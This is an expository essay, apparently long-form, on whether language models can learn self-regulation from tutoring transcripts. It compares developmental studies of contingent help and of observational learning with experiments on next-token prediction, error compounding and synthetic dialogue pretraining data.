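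Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade used this design with nine-and-a-half-month-old infants in *Social feedback to infants' babbling facilitates rapid phonological learning* (2008). Some mothers answered babbling with a full vowel, and others with a word that alternated consonants and vowels. According to the review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, infants answered with vowels produced more such vowels, and those answered with words produced more consonant-vowel syllables. Infants who heard the same kinds of speech, but not timed to their own babbling, did not adopt its patterns.

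This is the clearest evidence here that identical help can do more for the person it responds to. Within a single session, the infants in the contingent groups changed their babbling towards the particular kind of sound they heard, rather than just babbling more because somebody was paying attention.

A model reading tutoring transcripts can see what each reply responds to, which the second baby could not, although in both cases the replies are timed to somebody else. A transcript shows the pupil's "7 × 8 = 54" directly above the tutor's "What is 7 × 7?", so a reader can learn which question suits which mistake. The yoked infants had no way to learn this. To find out what a reader misses, researchers would have to compare people who are tutored with people who see the whole exchange, as studies of observers do. Infants learning to babble are also very different from pupils learning to check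 their work.

### From being helped to regulating oneself

Vygotsky's theory predicts that children whose adults regulate them well will come to regulate themselves, passing through a stage of private speech. This gain goes beyond improvement in particular skills such as babbling or long division.

Adam Winsler, Rafael Diaz and Ignacio Montero looked for that stage in 1997. They found that preschoolers who had just had an adult's help were more likely to succeed at the next item alone if they talked to themselves while doing it. We would expect this if the child were taking over the adult's part. But the researchers could not assign children to talk or stay silent, so close attention to the task might explain both the talking and the success.

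Most of the other evidence comes from watching parents help their children. Van de Pol and colleagues cite studies that link parental scaffolding to self-regulated learning, to success at puzzles and to long-division homework. In the homework study, by Pino-Pasternak and others, the contingency of the parents' help predicted children's performance even after the researchers controlled for the children's earlier scores and parenting style.

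Across many studies, the link between scaffolding and children's self-regulation is modest. In 2018 Valcan, Davis and Pino-Pasternak pooled 42 studies of parenting and executive functions, the abilities to hold things in mind, resist impulses and switch between rules. Cognitive parenting behaviours, a category that included scaffolding, correlated with children's executive functions at 0.20, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between children. Warmth and responsiveness correlated at least as strongly, at 0.25. If the exact fit between a child's errors and an adult's help were what built self-regulation, one might expect the cognitive behaviours to have the stronger correlation.

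Even the 4% may not be an effect of scaffolding, because children who are already able might draw better help from adults. Wood gives a thought experiment in which a perfectly contingent tutor teaches one gifted child and one who struggles. An observer who watched only the tutor could tell which child was which, because the tutor would give the struggling child much more help. A researcher who scores parents by how little they take over is therefore partly scoring the child. It is safer to score whether help rises after failures and falls after successes, since a tutor can follow that rule with any child.

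Some children make the rule of contingent tutoring easier for a tutor to follow. A child who asks for help at the right moment shows the tutor when it is needed, and Wood reports that children who know less tend to be worse at this. Wood and Wood (1999), in *Help seeking, learning and contingent tutoring*, studied 42 pupils aged 14 and 15 who used a computer program that taught algebra. The program gave help only on request, and used the contingent tutoring rule to move up or down five levels of help. Pupils with less prior knowledge did ask for help more often. Among them, those who asked more learned more and those who made more errors learned less, while errors made no difference for better-prepared pupils. Although all the pupils used the same program, their scores on a test taken beforehand still accounted for half of the variation in how well they later remembered the algebra.

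Genes could also produce the correlation. A parent who plans ahead and stays calm will probably scaffold well, and may pass on genes that help the child plan ahead and stay calm too. Children of parents who scaffold well would then tend to have these traits even if the scaffolding had no effect. Adjusting for the child's earlier scores, as Pino-Pasternak and colleagues did, reduces this problem but can't remove it, because genes may affect how fast a child improves as well as where the child starts.

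Random assignment addresses both objections. *Learning mechanisms influencing infants’ early socio-pragmatic abilities* describes a trial in which some carers received a phone-based service that encouraged them to respond to their infants, starting at about six months. These carers gave more replies that fitted what their infants were attending to or doing, and the infants communicated more before they could talk. Inherited traits are unlikely to explain the difference, since carers were assigned to the service at random. But communication is a different skill from self-regulation, and we can't tell from the trial whether these infants will later be better at catching their own mistakes.

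The evidence is therefore weakest on self-regulation, which matters most for the comparison with language models. Researchers have randomly assigned children to different kinds of help and measured their performance on block tasks, division, babbling and early communication. When they have measured self-regulation, they have mostly had to observe families without assigning the help children received. It is quite plausible that children learn to direct themselves by being corrected by adults, but no experiment here has shown that they must be the ones corrected. The fact that a language model was never the pupil is therefore a reason, though not a very strong one, to doubt that it can regulate itself.

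## What people learn by watching someone else being tutored

Unlike the infants in the yoked control, a student who watches a film of a tutorial can see the pupil's mistake, the tutor's reply and the correction that follows, and lacks only the chance to take part. This is about as close as a person can get to the position of a model trained on tutoring transcripts.

### Five ways to learn mechanics

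Chi, Roy and Hausmann (2008), in *Observing tutorial dialogues collaboratively*, compared five ways of learning to solve physics problems. An experienced instructor taught ten students, one at a time, to solve three problems in mechanics, and the researchers filmed each session. Ten pairs of other students then watched one film per pair while working on the same problems together. Ten more pairs worked on the problems with a text and no film. The remaining students worked alone, with either a film or the text. Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, gave these scores for deep knowledge, adjusted for what the students knew beforehand:

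| How the students learned | Adjusted score |
|---|---|
| With the tutor | 62.1% |
| Watching a film in pairs | 59.5% |
| Working in pairs with a text | 50.9% |
| Watching a film alone | 43.5% |
| Studying a text alone | 41.1% |

The pairs who watched a film did about as well as the tutored students, and significantly better than the pairs who worked together from a text alone. Ten tutored students are too few to rule out a modest advantage for tutoring.

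Solitary observers did much worse, scoring nearly 19 points below the tutored students and only 2.4 points above those who studied a text alone. They are the better comparison for a model, because a student who observes with a partner can also get feedback on their own mistakes when the partner objects.

*Learning by Watching Tutorial Videos* (Chen, 2022) describes an older experiment in which Michael Schober and Herbert Clark had students explain to a partner how to arrange tangram figures, pictures made from a few flat shapes. Other students overheard the explanations. The partners arranged the figures more accurately than the overhearers, probably in part because they could ask questions when they got lost.

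Chi and Roy thought that earlier studies of observers disagreed because some observers had been more engaged than others. Their active observing hypothesis is that people can learn a great deal from watching someone else's lesson if they work on the material as they watch. To test it, they divided the solitary observers by how often they did things like rewinding the tape or writing on the board. The active observers scored 54.2% and the passive ones 37.7%, which was lower than the score of the students who had no film. The solitary observers averaged 43.5% overall, which implies that only about one in three was active.

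Nobody told these students to be active, so the ones who rewound the tape may just have been more motivated. A pilot study by Chi and others avoided this problem by asking observers to explain things to themselves while they overheard someone learning to assemble a radio kit. These observers did as well as the people taking the lesson.

Despite its name, the active observing hypothesis is mostly about students being constructive or interactive. These are the top two of four levels that Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian (2017) use in *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*. Passive students only pay attention. Active students handle the material without adding to it, for example by copying "49 + 7 = 56" from the 7 × 8 lesson. Constructive students produce something that the material did not contain, such as an explanation, a question, or the answer to 7 × 9 worked out by the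 same method. Interactive students do this with a partner, building on each other's ideas.

### University students and schoolchildren

In *Comparing Learning from Observing and from Human Tutoring*, Muldner, Lam and Chi (2014) repeated the comparison with a different subject and less experienced tutors. In their first study, five tutors taught ten university students about diffusion, the way a drop of dye spreads through water. Twenty more students watched these tutorials in pairs, and another twenty watched the same tutors give a lecture. Every pair also filled in a workbook containing the problems the tutored students had worked on.

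On the test's 11 questions about unfamiliar situations, the tutored students and the pairs who watched tutorials both improved by just over one standard deviation. Those who watched lectures improved by about a third of a standard deviation, which could have been chance.

The second study, with 40 younger students, had different results. They learned less from watching tutorials in pairs than from having a tutor, and no more than from watching lectures. The pairs also didn't say much to each other about diffusion, which Muldner and her co-authors suspect held them back.

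The age difference matters for the comparison with language models. University students have spent years learning how to study. They can notice that they have stopped following, stop the film and try the problem again, so they already regulate themselves before the experiment starts. The younger students had the same chance to discuss what they saw but made less use of it. If observers need self-regulation to learn well from watching tutoring, their success is poor evidence that watching tutoring is a good way to acquire self-regulation.

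Another experiment tested schoolchildren who watched alone. Muldner, Dybvig and colleagues (2011), in *Learning by Observing Tutorial Dialogue versus Monologue Collaboratively or Alone*, showed 65 eighth-graders a film about diffusion. Each child watched either a tutorial or a lecture, alone or with a partner. The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

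Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a child achieved, so a child who goes from 20% to 60% has the same gain, 50%, as one who goes from 80% to 90%. Pairs gained 21% on average and solitary observers 5.5%.

On questions that the films answered outright, children who watched alone gained significantly more from the tutorial than from the lecture. But on questions that required going beyond the films, the average gain was only 2%, and it did not differ significantly between children who watched alone and those who watched in pairs, or between tutorials and lectures.

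It is uncertain whether people watching alone learn more from tutorials than from lectures. Chen tested 60 Chinese pupils aged 13 to 15 on a film about memory, sleep and diet, and found that they learned more from the tutorial than from the lecture only when they watched in pairs. Chen also describes a study by Cooper and others of 280 university students on a physiology course, in which students with low grades did better on quizzes after watching lectures than after watching tutorials.

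### Questions and mistakes

When a tutorial does teach observers more than a lecture, the pupil's questions may be part of the reason. Driscoll, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Vicarious learning*, tested this with computer-controlled characters who talked about computer literacy, which let the researchers keep the tutor's words the same in nearly every version. The virtual pupil asked deep questions, about why or how something happens, in some versions, and asked shallow questions or only made comments in others. Students who overheard the deep questions later wrote more, and included more relevant material, than students who overheard a monologue. No other difference was significant, so merely adding a second speaker apparently did little. Chen reports that Craig and others later put the same deep questions into a monologue, and that students then learned as much from it as from the dialogue.

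A pupil's mistakes also show a reader things that a plain statement that 7 × 8 is 56 would leave out. In the 7 × 8 lesson, the reader sees that 54 is an answer someone might give, that it is wrong, and that starting from 7 × 7 leads to the right one.

In the 2011 diffusion film, the tutor asked what forces molecules to the other side, and the pupil answered that it was pressure, the only misconception she stated outright. On the test question about why dye spreads, children who had watched her gained 0.47 of a possible point, compared with 0.26 for children who had watched the lecture. The lecturing tutor had also warned of mistakes, with phrases like "you might think that", so it may help to hear an error from someone who really believes it. But the researchers found this difference by looking through individual questions afterwards, so it is only weak evidence.

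Experiments that compared watching struggling pupils with watching fluent ones give more direct evidence. Chi and her co-authors cite a 1987 study by Schunk, Hanson and Cox, in which children learned subtraction better from watching a pupil who struggled than from watching one who had already mastered it. *Learning vicariously in a distributed environment* (Lee, McKendree and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar result for logic puzzles, and adds that observers preferred to watch the fluent pupils even though they learned less from them. However, the 2017 paper describes what seems to be the same puzzle study and reports that the difference was slight and not statistically significant.

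Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian think that observers learn from mistakes because seeing someone fail makes them try harder, and that this matters more than what the correction says. Their evidence comes from conversations between the university students who watched the diffusion tutorials. The tutored students said something wrong in 27 of 70 problem scenarios. Observers made an average of 8.4 comments about diffusion during these scenarios and 5.3 during the others. Hard problems could have caused both the mistakes and the extra talk, but observers also made more comments just after a mistake than just before it (3.7 compared with 2.9).

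The same observers discussed the tutored student's statements about twice as often as the tutor's. On average, they worked out 16.7 of the 22 workbook answers themselves and copied the rest from the film, while those who watched lectures worked out 10.9.

The evidence that the corrections themselves did not matter is much weaker. How much the observers learned was not significantly correlated with the number of mistakes or corrections in a film, but the analysis covered only ten pairs. With so few pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant. The actual correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so the observers may well have learned from the corrections too.

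These explanations have different implications for a language model. A standard model spends the same amount of computation on every token in pretraining, so a pupil's mistake can't prompt it to think for longer, although a surprising token usually changes the model's internal numbers more. If mistakes help people mainly by making them try harder, a model will miss most of the benefit, but if people learn from the corrections themselves, the text contains what a model would need.

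### Catching a way of working

Nearly all these studies tested subject knowledge. A student can learn about diffusion from a film without getting better at noticing mistakes, so high scores are weak evidence about self-regulation. A few results concern how observers work. In the diffusion study, observers tended to ask each other more questions in problem scenarios where the student in the film asked more (correlation 0.30). They may have been imitating the student, or some scenarios may have confused everyone.

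Lee and colleagues provide better evidence. They divided 36 students into two groups with similar prior knowledge and attitudes to discussion. Both groups spent four hours over two days reading online course notes about learning with technology. One group could also open recordings and transcripts of earlier students discussing the subject. After a third day of review and tests, the students discussed the course in small online chat groups for 40 minutes.

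Students who had seen the recordings and students who had read only the notes did equally well on the final test of knowledge, but the first group stayed on the subject in 82% of their statements, compared with 68% for the second. They also returned to it faster, with 33 of their 38 digressions lasting only one or two messages. Only six of the notes-only group's 20 digressions were that short, and the longest ran to 18 messages. When the notes-only students ran out of things to say, they drifted to subjects such as football and Elvis. Students who had seen the recordings sometimes proposed a discussion game from them instead, such as describing a concept to another person.

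This looks like a group bringing itself back to its task with a method its members had only watched. The students who had seen the recordings also gave more reasons for what they said and more often critically assessed "their own or another person's contribution", though this measure doesn't separate self-criticism from criticism of others. The chat took place within days of the recordings, so the habits might have been brief imitation. Still, the study shows that observing can change what people do in a new conversation, without a tutor there to remind them.

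### Overheard words

Small children are a useful comparison with the undergraduates because they have had much less time to learn how to study. The psychologist Nameera Akhtar and others tested whether they could learn words by overhearing conversations. According to *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output*, children of two and a half learned both new object names and new verbs this way, while children of about two learned only the names. Two-year-olds learned the names even when another activity distracted them. Younger children depend more on how the speakers behave. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding* describes a study in which 18-month-olds learned an overheard name only if both speakers were attending to the object together.

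These experiments made overhearing easy, as Foushee and Srinivasan (2024) point out in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*. Usually the speaker stressed a single new word and repeated it many times, often while pointing at the object, and little else was going on.

Learning by overhearing is harder in ordinary life. Laura Shneidman and Susan Goldin-Meadow (2012) recorded toddlers in a Yucatec Mayan village and in Chicago. People directed 605 utterances an hour at the Chicago toddlers and 55 at the village toddlers. In the village, up to 80% of what toddlers heard was meant for somebody else. The amount of speech directed at children predicted how their vocabulary grew, but the amount they could overhear did not. Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald got the same result with other toddlers, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Talking Directly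 to Toddlers Strengthens Their Language Skills*.

In a Tseltal Mayan community in southern Mexico, people speak to small children for under four minutes an hour, while the children hear about 21 minutes of speech between others. Yet *Tseltal children learn language with minimal child-directed speech* (2020), from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, reports that they say their first words at the same age as Western children. This doesn't show whether they learn from what they overhear or make very good use of the four minutes.

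Foushee and Srinivasan tested whether infants can learn words by overhearing them. Tseltal adults greet each other with honorifics that depend on age and sex, but nobody uses these to greet infants, so an infant who understands them must have learned them by overhearing. The researchers showed infants of about 11 months two faces at a time, such as an old woman and a young man, while the mother said one of the greetings with her eyes closed. On average the infants looked more at the matching face, and 11 of 15 did so individually, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. A second analysis that used more of the data gave a highly significant result, but it treated each 20-millisecond slice of looking as a separate observation, which probably makes the result seem more certain than it is.

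How well children learn from overhearing may depend on what they are used to. The psychologist Barbara Rogoff studies communities, many of them Indigenous communities in the Americas, where children are expected to learn by watching adults work and then joining in. She and Maricela Correa-Chávez had children aged 5 to 11 wait nearby while an adult showed a brother or sister how to build a toy. The waiting children had a different toy to play with and expected to build something else when their turn came. Guatemalan Mayan children whose mothers had little Western schooling watched the lesson more steadily, and learned more from it, than American children of European descent. Shneidman told Scientific American about preliminary data with a similar pattern, in which American children remembered more when someone taught them directly, while Mayan children remembered just as much when they overheard.

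Children can learn words or how to build a toy by watching someone else being taught, and paying attention to other people's lessons seems to be partly a learned habit. But a Mayan child who watches weaving also gets to weave, with adults nearby who can step in. Observation in these communities is only the first part of an apprenticeship.

### Active observation in a model

The four levels of engagement describe things that students visibly do, such as rewinding a tape or writing on a board, and a model in pretraining does neither. It still differs somewhat from a passive student because it has to predict every token, which a person half-watching a film doesn't do.

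Still, a model can predict the pupil's answer of 54 in the 7 × 8 lesson without attempting the problem. In Chi and her co-authors' terms, a constructive observer would produce something that isn't in the transcript.

A developer could have a model do something similar to what the radio-kit observers did. The training program might pause a lesson after the tutor asks "What is 7 × 7?" and have the model explain why the tutor chose that question, or how it would solve the problem itself, before showing it the rest of the lesson. The developer would also have to train the model on what it wrote, because writing alone doesn't change a model's weights. For a fair comparison, a second model should train on an equal amount of extra text copied from the lessons. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the additional training rather than the explanations.

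If the developer also checks the model's own answer against the tutor's 56 and trains the model on the result, the model is learning on-policy, from its own attempt. It is no longer only an observer, even though no tutor has responded to it. The most successful human observers were in much the same position, because they worked on the problems themselves and could compare their answers with the ones in the film. Their results show that people often don't need a tutor who responds to them personally, but don't show that these observers could have learned as much without attempting the problems.

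## What predicting a tutoring transcript trains a model to do

A model in pretraining also makes attempts, in a sense, because it predicts each token before the training program scores the prediction. But the program always treats the next token in the text as the right answer. If a pupil in a transcript multiplies two numbers incorrectly, the model is trained to predict the pupil's incorrect answer.

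### The loss on one lesson

The total penalty for a text, which researchers call the loss, is the sum of the penalties at each position:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each term uses the probability the model gave to the actual next token, given everything before it. The table shows invented probabilities for seven tokens from the 7 × 8 lesson, with each number or word counted as one token.

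| Next token in the lesson | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "54", the pupil's first answer | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The label that opens the tutor's turn | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| "What", the tutor's first word | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| The second "7" in "What is 7 × 7?" | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| "49", the pupil's reply | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "56", after "49 + 7 =" | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| "wrong", after "I had 54, that was" | 0.70 | 0.36 |

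The pupil's mistake accounts for about half of the total and has the largest effect on what the model learns. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the score of the token that came next with a force of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token, and lowers every other token's score with a force equal to that token's probability. The upward force on "54" is therefore 0.95. If the model gave the correct answer, "56", a probability of 0.90 at that point, the downward force on "56" is 0.90. When "56" appears later, the upward force on it is only 0.02.

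This doesn't ruin the model's arithmetic, because 56 follows 7 × 8 in most of the other training texts. Over a large body of text, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If pupils in lessons like this one write 56 in 90% of cases and 54 in 5%, the best possible predictor assigns those probabilities. In a printed multiplication table, it gives 56 a probability close to 1. So a good predictor learns how often different kinds of writer make a mistake, and infers from context which kind it is reading. The tutor in the lesson treats 54 as a failure, but the tutor's reply affects the loss only as more text to predict.

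### Corrections that come from another speaker

In a tutoring transcript, the correction usually follows a change of speaker. The pupil writes 54 and ends the turn, then a label introduces the tutor, who questions the answer. A model trained on many such lessons will assign a high probability to a correction after the tutor's label and a low probability while the pupil is still writing.

Suppose that pupils catch a wrong product before the end of their turn 2% of the time, and that tutors respond to nearly all the other mistakes. A perfect predictor would then give self-correction a probability of 0.02 immediately after the mistake, even if it had detected the mistake with certainty, because it is predicting what pupils do, and pupils rarely notice. Even the pupil in the 7 × 8 lesson says "that was wrong" only after two questions from the tutor, and checks 6 × 9 only when told to.

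In a first-person worked solution, by contrast, the same writer can make a mistake and correct it without a prompt. For example, someone working out the price of seven boxes at £8 each might write, "They cost 7 × 8 = £54. Wait, 7 × 7 is 49, so it's £56." "Wait" is a correction marker, a word that often comes before a change of course. A model that predicts such markers well has learned to predict when one person will change course partway through their work, which is much closer to what the model would need to do when it writes a solution itself.

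Text of this kind has drawbacks too. The loss still rewards predicting the 54, so a model could learn to make mistakes in order to repair them, like Ryle's clown. A developer can prevent this by leaving the mistaken tokens out of the loss, so that the model reads the mistake without learning to write it. Such text is also scarce because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing a solution, although developers can add text rich in self-checking to pretraining.

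### From predicting a tutor to correcting oneself

Some researchers think that good enough prediction brings the other abilities with it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the general case in a 2023 interview with *The New Yorker*, which Wallis (2026) quotes in *LLMs and the ZPD*. In Hinton's view, a model can become really good at predicting the next word only by understanding the text, so training it to predict forces it to understand. Applied to tutoring, the argument might run as follows:

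1. A model can predict a tutor's replies really well only if it detects the pupil's errors.
2. An error detector inside a model is available for any text the model processes, including its own.
3. A model with an error detector available will use it to correct itself.
4. So a model that predicts tutors really well can regulate itself.

Whether predicting a tutor requires detecting errors depends on how many of the answers in the transcripts are wrong. Suppose tutors always approve of right answers and question wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, a model that can't tell which ones has an average loss of at least 0.69 nats on the tutor's reaction, and a perfect detector would reduce this to zero. If 95% are wrong, the minimum loss without detection is 0.20 nats. If all of them are wrong, detection doesn't help, because a model that always expects the tutor to question the answer will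 always be right.

Some real collections are of the last kind. For *MATHDIAL*, Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) recruited 91 people with teaching experience to tutor a pupil simulated by a language model, in 2,861 conversations about maths word problems. Every conversation starts from a wrong solution. The teacher's first turn is usually generic, such as a request to go through the solution, so a model could predict it without using the pupil's working. Later turns are harder to predict that way, because a question that fits one mistake often doesn't fit another. Identifying the pupil's mistake helps a model predict "What is 7 × 7?" rather than a question about the meaning of the × sign.

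A model can write fluent dialogue without making the inferences that really good prediction would need. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared a model trained to continue conversations by ordinary next-token prediction with one trained to reason before writing the next turn. The reasoning model fitted human dialogue better. In one conversation, a parent was talking to a child with a rash. The ordinary model suggested that the child should perhaps go to the doctor, overlooking that a parent wouldn't send a sick child alone, while the reasoning model offered to call the doctor and stay at home. This supports Hinton's claim about really good prediction. In 2023, when Macina and colleagues asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor, it gave incorrect feedback 59% of the time. Current models are far better at maths, but the example shows that sounding like a tutor is weak evidence that a model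 can detect errors.

It is more plausible that the model could use a detector on its own text. A model applies the same weights to every token, whoever wrote it, so anything that detects a multiplication error in a pupil's turn could in principle detect one in the model's own answer. However, the detector may depend on cues that the model's answer lacks, such as the label that introduces a tutor.

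There is some evidence that models have abilities of this kind that they don't fully use. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) searched the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model for patterns that occur mainly in conversation. They chose one that is active on words like "Oh!" that express surprise or realization, and steered the model by adding this pattern to its activity as it wrote. They tested the model on 1,024 problems from Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Adding the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the pattern added, the model also checked its results against the target about six more times per problem.

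The model learned no arithmetic from the pattern, so it must already have been able to check more often and solve more problems than it normally did. But it had been trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, so this ability may not have come from pretraining. Errors are also unusually easy to detect in Countdown, because the problem states the number the answer should equal.

### Available but not used

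The Countdown result is also evidence against the claim that a model will use whatever ability it has to detect mistakes. If the model had already been using that ability fully, a nudge towards surprise should not have doubled its score. Pretraining might leave such an ability unused because a model that perfectly imitates the hypothetical pupils, who catch 2% of their mistakes, will let the other 98% pass.

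Learning to predict transcripts may even make a model more likely to err after a mistake. Suppose half of all pupils are careful and get 1% of multiplication problems wrong, while the other half are careless and get 30% wrong. Before seeing any answers, a good predictor expects an error rate of 15.5%. After one wrong answer, the odds are 30 to 1 that the pupil is careless, and the expected error rate rises to about 29%. This inference is sound for an unknown pupil. But if the model is writing the answers itself and treats its own slip as evidence about the writer it is continuing, one mistake will lead to more, whereas a learner who regulates their own work would become more careful.

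Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found this pattern in a simple task. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

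A constant small risk of error would also produce failures eventually, so the researchers measured whether the risk rose. They counted an addition as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so carried-over mistakes can't explain the results. They then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. With an error-free record, models still did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, probably because the text had grown long. Models did worse as the share of errors in the record increased, and larger models had the same problem.

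This is strong evidence that having a skill available is not enough. The models could do each addition and had everything they needed in front of them, but their own apparent mistakes made them less accurate instead of more careful. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction causes this. Their experiment doesn't prove it, since they did not compare models trained in different ways from scratch, but the example of the careless pupils would lead one to expect it. This explanation also fits the gap that other experiments have measured between correcting someone else's errors and correcting one's own.

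Reasoning models were not affected by the errors in the record, plausibly because post-training rewarded them for reaching correct answers, so imitating a careless writer no longer helped. If so, the argument from prediction fails because a model can have information available without using it, but other training can teach the model to use it.

### The argument from interaction

An older view is that prediction could never teach independent thinking, because people learn it only by interacting with others. Wallis, following Vygotsky, holds that children learn "scientific" thinking from adults in the zone of proximal development. This kind of thinking uses symbols to stand for things in the world. Wallis applies the view to language models, arguing that they do only "primitive thinking", which continues familiar sequences of activity without referring to anything.

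In Wallis's main example, a toddler, Amara, wakes up and makes a noise like "duck". She may only be complaining about her nappy, but her grandfather takes the noise as a request and brings her to the pond. After enough mornings like this, she learns that the noise leads to ducks, and much later that it refers to them. The adult treats the act as meaningful before it means anything to the child, as the mother does with the grasping baby in Vygotsky's account of pointing. The grandfather is also responding to Amara's own noise, and his response changes what happens to her.

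Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, adds an example based on one from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A child fetches bricks for a builder, who often asks for three blocks and then a pyramid. If the child starts to bring the pyramid unasked, the builder will probably assume that the child wants to finish the tower, but the child may have learned only the order of the requests. Similarly, a model might produce "What is 7 × 7?" after a pupil answers 54 because such questions often follow such answers in lessons, without grasping what the question is for.

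The argument is right that pretraining lacks interaction, since no transcript ever replies to the model. But Wallis supports the argument with anecdotes, a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze by repeating remembered sequences, and an interpretation of how models play chess. Neither paper reports an experiment on a language model.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because good prediction may require some of the representation that Wallis says models do without. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct can play quite well by continuing a written list of moves, and Wallis takes this to show that it is completing a performance and not reasoning about pieces. Wallis argues that nothing in the tokens reveals that "Nf3" and "Nc6" are the same knight at different times, but in the opening Wallis quotes, they are different knights, one White's and one Black's. A model has to keep track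 of the pieces in some form to continue the game legally, because most games soon reach positions that no earlier game contained.

The theory also seems hard to falsify. When a model gives a correct and useful explanation, Wallis can call this performing the social practice of convincing people. If every success counts as a performance, behaviour alone can't show that a model understands anything. Wallis does allow that models may fail because they lack particular "cognitive tools". The example given is that models could once add two and three but couldn't add a small number to an eight-digit one. Models have since learned to add long numbers without anything like Amara's grandfather, so at least some of these tools don't require a childhood.

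Even if Wallis is right about symbols, it doesn't follow that regulation requires interaction with a person. The argument would apply only to pretraining, since feedback in post-training does depend on what the model writes. The experiments on people don't settle the question, because they mostly tested subject knowledge.

### Rewriting web pages as conversations

In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct early test of synthetic dialogue in pretraining. They used a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) to rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations in seven styles. They then took a model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on 700 billion tokens, and trained copies of it on another 50 billion. About two-thirds of this additional text was mathematical, and every copy got the same amount of it. One copy was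 trained on the original pages, another on paraphrases of them, and the others on conversations. The table gives the copies' scores on GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren.

| Mathematical text in training | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 11.68% |
| Original pages | 12.96% |
| Two professors | 13.50% |
| A layman and a know-all | 17.74% |
| An interview | 20.92% |
| Two students | 21.30% |
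| A teacher and a student | 22.74% |
| A debate | 23.96% |
| Solving a problem together | 24.72% |
| The longest conversation about each passage | 25.78% |

Akter and colleagues report gains of 4.78 to 12.82 percentage points over the original pages. The 12.82-point gain came from the mixture of longest conversations. The range excludes conversations between professors, which produced a gain of only 0.54 points. The researchers read these conversations and found that each speaker assumed the other already understood the subject, so neither explained much. They concluded that a useful conversation needs a gap in knowledge, either between the speakers or between both speakers and the solution.

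The scores only partly support this. The layman and the know-all had the largest gap but produced the smallest gain of the remaining styles. Debates and joint problem solving, which need no teacher, did better than the teacher and student. Akter and colleagues suggest that a gap between speakers helps more with general knowledge, while working together to close a shared gap helps more with maths. They proposed this after seeing the results. A simpler explanation is that the professors' conversations added the least to the original pages. Their wording was also closest to the source.

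The size of the model that wrote the conversations mattered less. The score was still 22.37% when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the problem-solving conversations. Rewriting by a strong model wasn't enough, since paraphrases from the same 70-billion-parameter model didn't help. But the experiment didn't test a monologue in which that model added the same explanations. This comparison matters because Craig and others found that a monologue worked as well as a dialogue when they tested overheard questions.

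MIND measured whether models solved problems, not whether they regulated themselves, so a model could score higher by making fewer mistakes without detecting any. The conversations may also have contained few mistakes, because the prompts asked for faithful discussions of the source pages. Synthetic dialogue can be unnaturally tidy. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) compared synthetic conversations between adults and children with real ones and found that the synthetic speakers used longer, more grammatical sentences and stayed too close to each other in meaning. A model trained only on such dialogue may get few examples of the muddled half-answers that real tutors deal with.

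### What later experiments add

Developers still use these conversations. *OctoLong* (2026) includes 657,135 of them in its mid-training data, which a model trains on between pretraining and post-training. But later comparisons make it less clear that the benefit comes from dialogue itself.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports the largest gain. The developers started with word problems whose solutions were in computer code. Training on these lowered the model's score on 200 GSM8K questions from 28.5% to 25.0%, but training on versions rewritten as conversations raised it to 65.5%. The rewriting also changed the code into ordinary language, the form required for GSM8K solutions, so the dialogue format may not account for the whole gain.

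Other ways of restructuring text also work. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote web pages in several formats without dialogue between characters and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each. The best ordinary web dataset averaged 13.77 across 12 tests. Maths problems with worked solutions averaged 15.31, tables 14.83, lists of questions and answers 14.45, and tutorials 14.30. These differences are modest, and the study did not include MIND's conversations. But if tables can help, some of MIND's gain probably came from making the steps in a page explicit, regardless of who the speakers were.

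Kim and colleagues come closest to comparing dialogue with a single voice. They briefly trained small models on solutions with correct answers to the same problems, written either as conversations between several characters or as monologues. They then rewarded the models for solving Countdown problems. After 40 steps of training with rewards, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 38% accuracy if it had first trained on conversations and 28% if it had trained on monologues. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

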